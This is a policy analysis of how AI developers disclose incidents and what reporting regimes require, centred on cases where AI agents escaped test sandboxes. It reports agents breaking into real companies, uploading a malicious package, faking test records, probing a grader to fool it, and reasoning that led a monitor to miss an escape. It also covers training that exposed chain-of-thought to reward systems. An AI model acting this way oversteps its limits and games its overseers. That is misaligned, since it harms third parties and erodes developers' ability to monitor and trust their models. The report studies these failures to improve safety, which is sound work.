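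The evidence was harder to analyse than flight recorder data. The records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them, using about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and the investigators could not rule out that some had misled them. The agents under investigation had faked entries in about 7% of the records, though all the faked entries that the investigators found were small tests.

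OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. It withheld some figures and some detail about how it had trained and used the main model. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the investigators paraphrased the rest. They state that, except where they note it, OpenAI cut nothing else important to their conclusions. Unlike INPO's reviewers, they depended on an invitation, and they admit that their wish not to deter companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their judgements in drafting and editing.

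Despite these limits, the second investigation produced a different explanation of the attack, which affects the remedy. OpenAI's technical report presents the attack mainly as an attempt to steal answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mostly trying to find out how the grader worked so that they could fool it. Keeping answers off the internet would help against theft, but it would do little to stop agents that already have the answer and are trying to make it look legitimate.

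### Anthropic searches its own records

Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its own test runs. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. Among 141,006 test runs, it found six, making up three incidents, in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. When Anthropic published its findings on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, it had reached two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything.

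Anthropic's incidents had a different cause from OpenAI's. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the security test environments, had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems ran it before the repository removed it about an hour later.

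OpenAI's agents had exploited previously unknown flaws to get out, while Anthropic's models had used access that was already open. Anthropic would have found nothing by checking for OpenAI's particular flaws. It discovered its own fault because it searched for the same outcome, a model on the internet when it should not have been. A prompt notice of what happened can therefore be more useful to a company with good records than a full explanation a month later.

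In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found runs that its first search had missed, including a fourth break-in from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Anthropic published these results on 9 September and withdrew part of its July explanation at the same time.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation. In September, it concluded that the models had disregarded strong evidence that the internet was real and had been reckless in pursuing their task. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs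 based on what Claude said. Anthropic took six weeks to correct its account, while Microsoft took about six months to correct its account of its stolen key. Before the correction, a competitor that relied on the July account might have checked its network settings but not changed how it trained its models.

Anthropic also changed its own practices. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) credits OpenAI's disclosure with showing that Anthropic needed to strengthen the sandbox itself as well as configure it correctly. Anthropic added a monitor that blocks an escape attempt before the model can carry it out, then ends the task. Outside testers of unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now commit to checking that the test environment is isolated before every test and confirming that each task has a solution. They must also phrase limits as instructions ("You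 should not access the internet") instead of factual claims, which may turn out to be wrong.

The details of OpenAI's incident were also useful in research. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training exercises that allowed cheating, then put it into simulations based partly on the Hugging Face attack. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated companies. Several of Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. This supports OpenAI's view that rewards for cheating contributed to the attack. Because it comes from a competitor using different models, it is the closest thing to an independent test of that explanation, although a simulation cannot reproduce everything that happened in July.

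One of Anthropic's findings is directly relevant to OpenAI, whose response relies heavily on monitoring what models write as they reason. Anthropic tested a new monitor of this general kind on its own incidents and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor, too, to conclude that nothing was real. Anthropic's live blocking monitors did catch that case. OpenAI could use this result without learning how either kind of monitor works.

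### Meta, Google and a shared supplier

Meta disclosed its incident on 5 August. Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 in a letter to Meta's chief executive about the safeguards. Meta said in a statement, quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), that Irregular had mistakenly given the model internet access and that the model had then exploited a flaw in another company's service. The Indian Express reported Google's incident in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

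The evidence doesn't establish that earlier disclosures by other companies led Meta or Google to check their own records. Meta compared its incident to those at other companies, but that doesn't show why it checked. It announced an investigation rather than a list of changes.

The common supplier is another possible explanation. Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that all the later public disclosures about its test environment concern the same underlying problem that a customer first disclosed on 30 July, the date of Anthropic's post. If so, Meta's case is not an independent failure, and Irregular was well placed to warn its other customers. But Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario in each of its first three incidents. The two companies may mean different things by "scenario", or one account may be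 incomplete.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also had an incident during testing. It reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online in a test where it had deliberately been given internet access. The institute told GitHub, the developer platform the model had used, before publishing the report, and helped remove what the model had left behind.

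### The same training error at two companies

An earlier pair of disclosures shows how hard it is to prove that one company learned from another. Developers read a model's written reasoning to catch bad intentions. If the system that assigns rewards during training can also see that reasoning, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning without behaving any better. Anthropic and OpenAI both try to keep the reasoning hidden from that system, and both disclosed that they had failed to do so.

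The first report came from Anthropic, which had exposed the model's chain of thought (CoT) to the reward system in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected two earlier models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that Anthropic had already found a separate, smaller error of this type in one of those models. Its guess is that checking 100 random samples would probably have caught the larger error. It also praises OpenAI for seeming to have avoided the problem.

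In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made a similar mistake, which it found by running a new tool that automatically detects such exposure on past training. Anthropic's report may have prompted OpenAI to build the tool, but the tool may also have come from OpenAI's existing work. Redwood had heard that people at OpenAI had long been working to keep rewards away from the reasoning.

OpenAI's disclosure also shows how a missing design detail can limit a lesson. The company argued that the error had probably done little harm. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees, and estimates that OpenAI's case removes about 80% of the worry the error had raised, but it leaves open a question about the number of training attempts. The faulty grader scored 1.5% of the attempts for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model wrote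 down a dangerous goal and lost reward for it in 0.1% of those, that would be 15 of every million training attempts. In a run of a million attempts, 15 penalties would probably teach the model nothing, but a run of a billion would include 15,000, perhaps enough to teach it to stop writing such goals down.

OpenAI knows the real total but left it out as commercially sensitive. Instead, it reported experiments that found no substantial change in the reasoning, though nearly all of them exposed more samples to the error than the training of any released model had. The reviewer found this convincing for the kinds of change that OpenAI had tested, but not for rarer ones such as hiding a dangerous goal. Other developers can check their own training for the same error without knowing the total, but outsiders need it to judge how much harm the error did at OpenAI.

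### Late disclosures

Other incidents became public more slowly. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Outside researchers, not the developer, revealed another incident, involving a wiki. Anthropic's false tip to the police went undiscovered for about ten weeks.

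Delays like these can happen because a company doesn't notice an incident or because it doesn't tell anyone about it, and the two problems need different remedies. A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident, like the 72-hour limits in aviation and cybersecurity, doesn't help when the evidence sits unnoticed in the logs. Anthropic's January break-in went undetected for about seven months, and the company found it only because it was preparing evidence for someone else. At OpenAI in May, a team had seen the signs, but the information went no further.

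In September OpenAI introduced a policy on disclosing incidents of this kind. By 16 October it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). Old cases are still useful, because a competitor can search its own records for the same behaviour, as Anthropic did in July. But OpenAI wrote the policy, so it decides which events count, beyond whatever the law requires. The number of published cases is a poor guide to which company is safest, as with hospitals' incident counts, because a company that has published none may not have searched its records.

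## What rules and channels now exist for sharing AI incidents?

OpenAI was largely free to choose what it told the public about the Hugging Face break-in. Mission Local quotes Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, as saying that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. OpenAI notified authorities in the European Union, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara. But EU rules did not require OpenAI to explain to its competitors what had gone wrong. In October, US federal agencies published voluntary guidance with a definition that closely fits the break-in.

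### Agreements between companies

The Frontier Model Forum runs a confidential channel between developers. Six of its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have piloted the sharing agreement signed in March 2025. It covers three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities and weaknesses**, such as poisoned training data or a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards.
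- **Threats**, such as a group trying to steal or manipulate a model, and the methods it uses.
- **Capabilities of concern**, which could cause large-scale harm. Examples are helping to make biological weapons, attacking computers and acting autonomously.

A company may use the information it receives for nine purposes: detecting threats, training models to be safer, preparing for incidents, evaluating models, strengthening safeguards, doing safety research, writing safety policies, monitoring for abnormal behaviour, and finding weaknesses in its own systems. For example, Google could train its model to resist a jailbreak reported by Anthropic, but could not use the same report to make the model better at selling products. Some cases will be harder to classify, because a method that keeps an agent to its instructions also makes it more useful.

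A jailbreak fits easily into these categories. The Hugging Face break-in fits in part, because it revealed what autonomous agents could do. But some of its most useful lessons were about management, and these do not clearly belong to any category. For example, a security alert in June did not stop the test.

The Forum does not describe any event that would oblige a member to share information, or any deadline for doing so. It designed the legal arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but a private agreement cannot shield a company from regulators or lawsuits. The Forum reports that the first year led to concrete safety improvements at member companies, but it gives no examples, so outsiders cannot check this. Anthropic has said that OpenAI's public announcement prompted the search of its own records, so in that case a competitor learned the lesson without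 the Forum.

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would impose firmer rules. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that Nvidia launched in July 2026, published a draft of the proposal on 4 August. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote it, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Hugging Face had itself been the victim of an incident within the previous month.

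Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists the events that SAFE members would have to report. These include an AI system entering or exploiting another organisation's system without permission, breaching confidential information, or continuing to probe a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. Members would also have to report certain near misses. Companies would have to report an incident even if the model mistook its environment for a simulation, so Anthropic's test incidents would count.

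Under the draft, members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible and tell customers about a credible exposure of their data within 72 hours, according to Cybersecurity Dive. They would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. Where appropriate, they would publish a preliminary report within 30 days, and they would provide an update on their repairs within 90 days.

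OpenAI would have met the first of these deadlines easily, since it disclosed its part in the attack within two days of tracing it to its agents. SAFE might have made more difference earlier, when OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission on 26 May. If that counted as a reportable near miss, other developers could have had a warning more than a month before the attack. But someone at OpenAI would first have had to recognise the event as reportable.

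SAFE's reviews would also check whether a cloud, testing or data supplier had undermined the safeguards the developer relied on, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026). A central reviewer with reports from both Anthropic and Meta could have noticed that Irregular had supplied the test environment in each case. SAFE could then turn the finding into something members can use directly, such as a test, a detection rule or a recommended configuration. For unintended access to real systems, the draft's possible remedies include blocking all network connections by default and stopping an agent automatically when its permissions are unclear.

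SAFE only partly resembles NASA's ASRS, which supporters say it follows. Nvidia's Justin Boitano compared the software that records an agent's actions to a flight recorder, but ASRS relies on people's own accounts. ASRS also protects reporters from some penalties, whereas Axios points out that SAFE has no formal safe harbour. An Nvidia security executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". However, The Stack notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, which have disclosed many of the known incidents, do not belong to the alliance.

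SAFE had not started work by September, when the Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed it as a request for comments. The alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host for shared software projects, on 2 September.

Developers set their own notification policies. In October, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, promised to alert affected governments and organisations immediately once the company is confident that an incident has occurred, but did not commit to a deadline, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*. In August, while searching 50 petabytes of old data, OpenAI had identified a Medicare breach that occurred in Australia in June. It did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox. A rule requiring notice within 72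 hours of discovery would have brought the warning forward by at least a week, although the breach would still have gone unnoticed for more than a month. Lehane said OpenAI should have been much faster and would support formal reporting rules.

### State laws in California and New York

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, and the statute recognises four kinds:

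1. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.
3. Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

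The Hugging Face break-in doesn't fall under the loss-of-control category because nobody was injured, even though "loss of control" is the plainest description of what happened. California lawmakers had narrowed an earlier provision on hacking to cover only cases involving physical harm, according to San Francisco Public Press.

Only the deception category could plausibly have applied. The statute exempts deception only in evaluations designed to provoke it, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. Mission Local describes the duty more narrowly, as limited to incidents outside an evaluation. Even if the exemption did not apply, the state would have needed to find that the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe.

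According to Brookings, a developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. Members of the public can also file reports, so victims and outside researchers don't have to wait for the developer. Large developers must separately send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to the California Legislature. These summaries could reveal a danger before it causes an incident, but only the state receives them.

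Other developers may learn little even from a reportable incident. According to the text published by Counsel Stack, the law requires a report to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. These items cover layer 1 of an incident report. The law does not require the report to give the root cause, the failed defences or the fix.

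California may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, which may encourage companies to write more frankly. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary that anonymises and combines details of the incidents. Combining the details will probably remove much of what a competitor would need, especially if only a few incidents qualify.

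New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours but lacks the whistleblower protections common in other frontier AI rules, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Those protections matter because an employee may know about an incident that managers have overlooked or chosen not to report.

The bill New York's legislature first passed would have required developers to report events with only the potential for serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. If New York applies a threshold similar to California's, developers will not have to report an event like the Hugging Face break-in, so the shorter deadline will make no difference. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would override both states' reporting rules.

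### Two duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act contains separate duties for AI systems in risky uses and for the most capable general-purpose models.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control safety equipment, to report serious incidents. They must notify the authority in the country where the incident happened, normally within 15 days. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The article generally does not cover frontier models being tested inside a company.

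Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which include the main frontier models. Their developers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission has been able to fine developers that fail to do so since 2 August 2026, three weeks after the Hugging Face break-in.

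The Act counts an event as a serious incident only if it has already caused harm, including serious harm to people's health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights. It is unclear whether a break-in that exposes four private code repositories qualifies. OpenAI decided to notify the authorities, but that does not show it was required to.

The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* states that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages. OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about the Australian breach. The institute thinks the unclear definition may be partly responsible, and wants authorities to interpret it in light of the law's purpose. This broader reading would probably lead to more reports, but a developer facing a fine could argue that the text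 does not support it.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a more detailed way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but the duty in Article 55 applies whether or not a company signs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, and Meta has refused. Signatories should send a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. They should then send further reports until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

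The code also asks for far more than California does. A report should describe the chain of events, the harm, the root cause, any safeguards that failed or were bypassed, and the company's response, along with any available data on near misses connected to the incident. A complete report would therefore cover layers 1 to 4. The AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, so a developer can give the AI Office more detail than it would publish. But the Commission can use what it learns to enforce the law against the developer.

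### What China requires

China has no single reporting law for frontier AI, but its cybersecurity rules cover some of the events such a law would. Measures from the Cyberspace Administration of China, in force since November 2025, require network operators to report incidents that damage networks, systems or data and exceed a set level of severity. One threshold is a leak of a million people's personal information. Ordinary operators must report to the provincial cyberspace authority within four hours, while operators of critical infrastructure must report within one hour.

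These deadlines are much shorter than those in the EU or California, so a first report can contain little about the cause. A fuller report covering the cause and lessons learned is due within 30 days after the operator has dealt with the incident. Authorities may reduce or waive penalties for an operator that had reasonable protections in place, reported promptly and tried to limit the damage. This provision is closer to the FAA's waiver for pilots than anything in SB 53 is.

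Damage to networks or data triggers the duty to report, whatever the cause. An AI agent that broke into another company's systems could therefore trigger it, while an agent that tried to escape a test and failed probably would not. A separate 2023 regulation on generative AI requires providers to report illegal content to the authorities and take steps such as retraining the model. It is meant more to control content than to prevent accidents. Neither rule gives other developers a general right to receive the lessons.

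### Federal guidance in the United States

On 16 October 2026, CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten practices for handling incidents while training and testing AI agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the three federal agencies call AI "super intelligence", or SI, because an executive order directs them to use that term in official communications.

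Wei and Heim had found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. An article in the National Law Review by Frances Green, a lawyer, sets out the two definitions that the agencies adopted:

| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| SI control incident | One or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, where these set the scope of a task or ensure human oversight |
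| SI control near miss | An event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one |

An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. The definition therefore excludes data leaks caused by instructions in a malicious email, as in the EchoLeak flaw. The distinction helps in finding causes, since hidden instructions and an agent's own persistence require different defences. But the harm to the victim may be the same, and a developer may not know at first which kind of failure has occurred.

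Unlike SB 53's definition, this one does not require anyone to be hurt. The Hugging Face break-in clearly qualifies. OpenAI's incident in May probably does too, because its agents had already got around the operator's controls to reach the internet.

Under the reporting practices, developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including organisations that were not its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with their security staff. They should pass lessons to other companies in the supply chain, such as testing firms and infrastructure providers. After meeting any legal duties, they should send details of control incidents and near misses to NIST's AI centre and the NSA's AI security centre. Where appropriate, they should also make details public as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

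The agencies ask that voluntary reports focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which systems it compromised. That information would help other developers much more than a list of affected servers. Companies should also keep whatever model weights, reasoning traces and records of blocked actions an investigation needs.

All of this is voluntary, but Green expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, which could let courts and insurers enforce them indirectly. Green also notes that the agencies do not address legal privilege, and advises companies to consider having a lawyer direct investigations to preserve it. Schwarcz and colleagues found that this often leaves no written record of the causes, so companies that follow the advice may have less to share.

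TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security firm Mitiga, argues that the guidance overlooks the organisations that agents attack. It estimates that about half of the incidents disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. The criticism is only partly fair, because the guidance does tell developers to notify victims. But it offers little advice to a hospital or government department that finds an unknown agent in its systems. Mitiga sells services to organisations of that kind.

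NIST also intends to revise its general guide to handling computer security incidents and may add a part on AI malfunctions and unintended actions, according to MeriTalk. It plans a "community of interest" in which organisations would exchange lessons from AI incidents. These plans came out of a workshop attended by more than 400 people. NIST has set no deadlines for them.

### Public databases and flaw reports

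Anyone can read the public databases of AI incidents, including developers in countries with no reporting law. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, accepts reports from the public, and its editors group articles about the same event into one record. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to collect events from news coverage. Both databases depend heavily on published accounts, so they rarely contain near misses that companies kept to themselves. The OECD has also proposed a common format for reports so that governments can compare incidents across borders.

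Manifold Security, an AI security firm, has found that those accounts explain little. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes the firm's public ledger of 59 incidents, from July 2025 to September 2026, in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. Companies took a median of 70 days from the agent's first action to disclose an incident. Only 24% of the incidents, or about 14, came with a full account of the root cause, and 12% came with the exact model and version. These figures exclude anything companies shared privately, but they reflect the information available to a developer outside the private channels.

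The 70 days also include any time before the developer noticed the incident. A deadline that runs from discovery, like California's, would not shorten that time.

Flaw reports can reveal a weakness before it causes an incident. A researcher who finds a way around a model's safeguards can report it to the developer, much as with ordinary software, and some developers promise not to sue people who do this in good faith. Security specialists disagree about how far software disclosure practices apply to AI. Jack Nelson of Ivanti, a software company, told IT Brew that entries in the CVE catalogue of software flaws are a decent guide to what an AI disclosure should contain. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues that when a model uses access it should not have had, there may be no flaw to catalogue or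 patch.

The Hugging Face incident supports both views. OpenAI's agents exploited flaws in JFrog's software, which JFrog could patch, but the patch could not remove the agents' tendency to cheat on impossible tasks. Krell expects the most valuable lessons to come from near misses, in which an agent tests a boundary but fails to cross it, so there is no victim to report it.

The FLARE-AI study found that when someone reports a flaw to one AI developer, other developers seldom seem to hear about it. An AI developer, like a cloud provider, can fix its own system without telling anyone.

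### Which channels reach other developers

| Channel | Who reports, and to whom | What triggers a report | Deadline | Legal protection | Do lessons reach other developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement (voluntary) | Six companies, to each other | No fixed event; information in three categories | None stated | Limits on use; no immunity from regulators or lawsuits | Yes, within the group |
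| SAFE (proposed) | Members, to SAFE and affected organisations | Unauthorised access, breaches of confidential information and certain near misses | Four business days to SAFE | Confidentiality; no safe harbour | Yes, as shared recommendations |
| SB 53 (mandatory) | Frontier developers, to California | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | Exempt from public records law | Only through an anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
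| RAISE Act (mandatory from 2027) | Large developers, to New York | Serious safety incidents | 72 hours | No general safe harbour | No routine exchange |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (mandatory), with the code of practice (voluntary) | Developers of models with systemic risk, to the AI Office | Serious incidents; the code includes serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | Protection of trade secrets; no immunity | No routine duty |
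| EU AI Act, Article 73 (mandatory) | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | Serious incidents | Normally 15 days | Protection of trade secrets; no immunity | No routine duty |
| Chinese cybersecurity measures (mandatory) | Network operators, to the authorities | Damage above a set severity | Usually four hours; one for critical infrastructure | Possible leniency for prompt reports | No general right to receive them |
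| NIST, NSA and CISA practices (voluntary) | Developers, to victims, suppliers, agencies and the public | Control incidents and near misses | None fixed | None of their own | Recommended, but not required |
| Public databases (voluntary) | Anyone, or software that scans the news | Publicly known harms and hazards | None | None of their own | Yes, but usually without the root cause |
| Flaw reports (voluntary) | Researchers and users, to a developer | A suspected flaw | By agreement | Some developers promise not to sue | Seldom |

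The mandatory channels all send reports to a government. These reports can help officials spot a dangerous company, but competitors learn from them only if the officials or the developer pass the lesson on. The two company schemes in the table are meant to share information with other developers, but one covers six firms that choose what to share, and the other is still a draft.

The EU's code of practice calls for the fullest incident reports. But Kara notes in a brief for GovAI that EU rules don't require an independent investigation of an incident or routine sharing of its lessons across the industry. The AI Office could therefore have a detailed report on why one developer's agents escaped while other developers continue to run agents with the same weakness.

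## Which parts of the older systems would work for frontier AI?

A detailed report on one developer's failure does little to help other developers if only a regulator sees it. Aviation and nuclear power built channels for sharing such lessons more widely, and several researchers want to copy parts of them for AI. Each channel depended on conditions in its own industry, and frontier AI meets only some of those conditions.

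Developers have enough in common to learn from each other. They train their models in similar ways, use much of the same software and sometimes buy tests from the same supplier. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave a reward system access to reasoning that should have been kept from it, and models from at least four companies broke into real systems during tests. Airlines that fly the same aircraft can learn from each other's failures, and shared methods give AI developers some of the same benefit.

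A reactor runs for decades, but a frontier model may have a successor within months, so a warning about one model's quirks soon goes out of date. Warnings about how a company trains or tests its models stay useful for longer, because the same mistake can affect several models. Anthropic's reward error, for example, affected three before the company disclosed it.

| Feature | Condition that made it work | Does frontier AI meet it? |
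|---|---|---|
| Protected reports from staff | Many people saw failures at first hand and feared punishment for admitting them | Partly; few people see an agent fail |
| Trusted intermediary | The recipient could not punish or compete, and the industry agreed to use it | Not yet |
| Pooled operating data | Dozens of companies recorded similar operations in similar ways | No, though developers could share tests |
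| Peer review backed by insurers | Companies paid for each other's failures and rarely competed | Mostly not |
| Independent investigation | Investigators could demand evidence and had methods for finding causes | Not yet; a law could supply the power sooner than research supplies the methods |
| Mandatory reports of serious events, with voluntary reports of near misses | Clear definitions, and separate channels for punishment and learning | It could, with better definitions |

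### Protected reports from individual staff

A pilot who misreads a chart usually finds out soon afterwards, but an AI agent may fail in one of thousands of test runs with nobody watching. Anthropic's staff did not know about three break-ins until they searched the company's records, so a promise of immunity could not have led them to report earlier.

Staff do sometimes notice precursors. The OpenAI team that saw the agents' message board in May could have used an outside channel when its internal warning led to no action. Such channels may need to suit different jobs. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary programmes at the FAA, for groups such as pilots, mechanics and cabin crew. In AI, the groups might be researchers, security staff and the contractors who build tests.

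AI researchers would need a different kind of protection than pilots do. The FAA's waiver lets pilots keep their licences, but AI researchers have no licence to lose. They are more likely to fear for their jobs, so a law against retaliation would help them more than immunity from a regulator. Removing names from reports would help less than in aviation, because only a few people may have worked on the model. Wei and Heim point out that labour unions, which help run the airlines' staff programmes, hardly exist in AI.

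People outside the company see some failures first, as Hugging Face did. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, treats reports from the public, journalists and watchdog groups as a separate channel. But most users will not think of reporting a problem to a government. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a public authority. A developer's own complaints desk may therefore receive more reports than an official hotline, provided that someone there can recognise a safety problem.

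### A trusted intermediary

Pilots can tell NASA about their mistakes because NASA neither fines them nor competes with their employers. Wei and Heim also mention that a regulator may not want to collect reports that make its own work look bad, while a body that does not regulate has less reason to avoid such reports.

A neutral host does not guarantee that companies will take part. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for American railways, modelled on the aviation one. Only 23 of 800 railway companies took part, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. Half a dozen AI developers should be easier to persuade than 800 railways, but a single refusal would remove a much larger share of the evidence.

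The Frontier Model Forum already has the leading developers as members. It argues that a narrow exchange brings together the teams who can act on the information, and that members quickly lose trust if they fear penalties or commercial harm. These are good reasons to have such a channel, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) said the details of how the Forum's channel is implemented and used were unclear.

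*Safe for Whom?*, a CircleID article by Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official and pilot, argues for a public role. Accascina once strayed into controlled airspace after another radio call drowned out part of an instruction. He reported the incident to NASA because NASA was a public body with no interest in blaming him. SAFE, the exchange proposed by the Open Secure AI Alliance, would have no such body at its centre. Under its draft, governments and standards organisations could only be "non-controlling observers".

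Accascina does not want governments to run SAFE or read its confidential reports. He wants public institutions to help define incidents and spread the lessons, under the rule "reports confidential, lessons public". Exceptions would be narrow, documented, reviewable and temporary. The company involved could correct errors and point out dangers, but could not decide alone what to publish. His best argument is that anyone with model weights and enough computers can build AI systems, so if members keep the lessons to themselves, developers outside the group will repeat mistakes that members already understand. Publication could help attackers while a flaw remains open, but a temporary exception would deal with that.

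In the United States, NIST is the closest equivalent to NASA, because it writes standards and does not fine AI companies. But the federal practices of October 2026 also ask developers to report to the NSA, an intelligence agency. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a second federal channel. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force has told developers they must disclose incidents immediately, and has put an under secretary of war in charge of designing the process. Companies may reasonably doubt that these officials want the reports only to learn from them.

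### Pooled operating data

ASIAS can compare airlines because they fly similar aircraft and record similar measurements. AI developers have plenty of records but no common way of counting. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in about four of every 100,000 test runs, and its count rose when it searched again. OpenAI could not use that first rate as a benchmark because its tests and tools differ and it may define a "run" differently.

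Having few members causes another problem. Suppose that *n* companies contribute a figure and each learns the average. Any member can then work out the total for the others:

total for the others = (*n* × average) − own figure

An average across 46 airlines reveals almost nothing about any one of them. If only two AI developers shared an average, each could use its own figure to calculate the other's exactly. With six developers, one very bad result would raise the average noticeably, and the others might guess whose it was.

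Developers could share tests instead. Each company could run the same set of impossible tasks and privately compare its result with a published range. NIST plans to study how companies should log AI systems' activity and what technical evidence they should exchange, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. If companies logged activity in the same way, pooling their records would be more practical later.

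### Peer review backed by insurers

Power companies accepted inspections by each other's engineers partly because an accident at one would hurt them all. AI companies share some of that concern. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* recounts how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used OpenAI's break-in to argue that the whole industry should slow down. But AI companies also compete directly, and a visiting engineer could learn a great deal about how the host trains its models.

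OpenAI and Anthropic tried something similar to INPO's reviews in 2025, when they tested each other's models. Felstead (2026) notes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that they used only models already on the market, possibly because they feared that sharing unreleased ones would attract regulators' attention. INPO's reviewers examine how people work as well as how the equipment performs, but testing a finished model can't show how people work at the company that built it.

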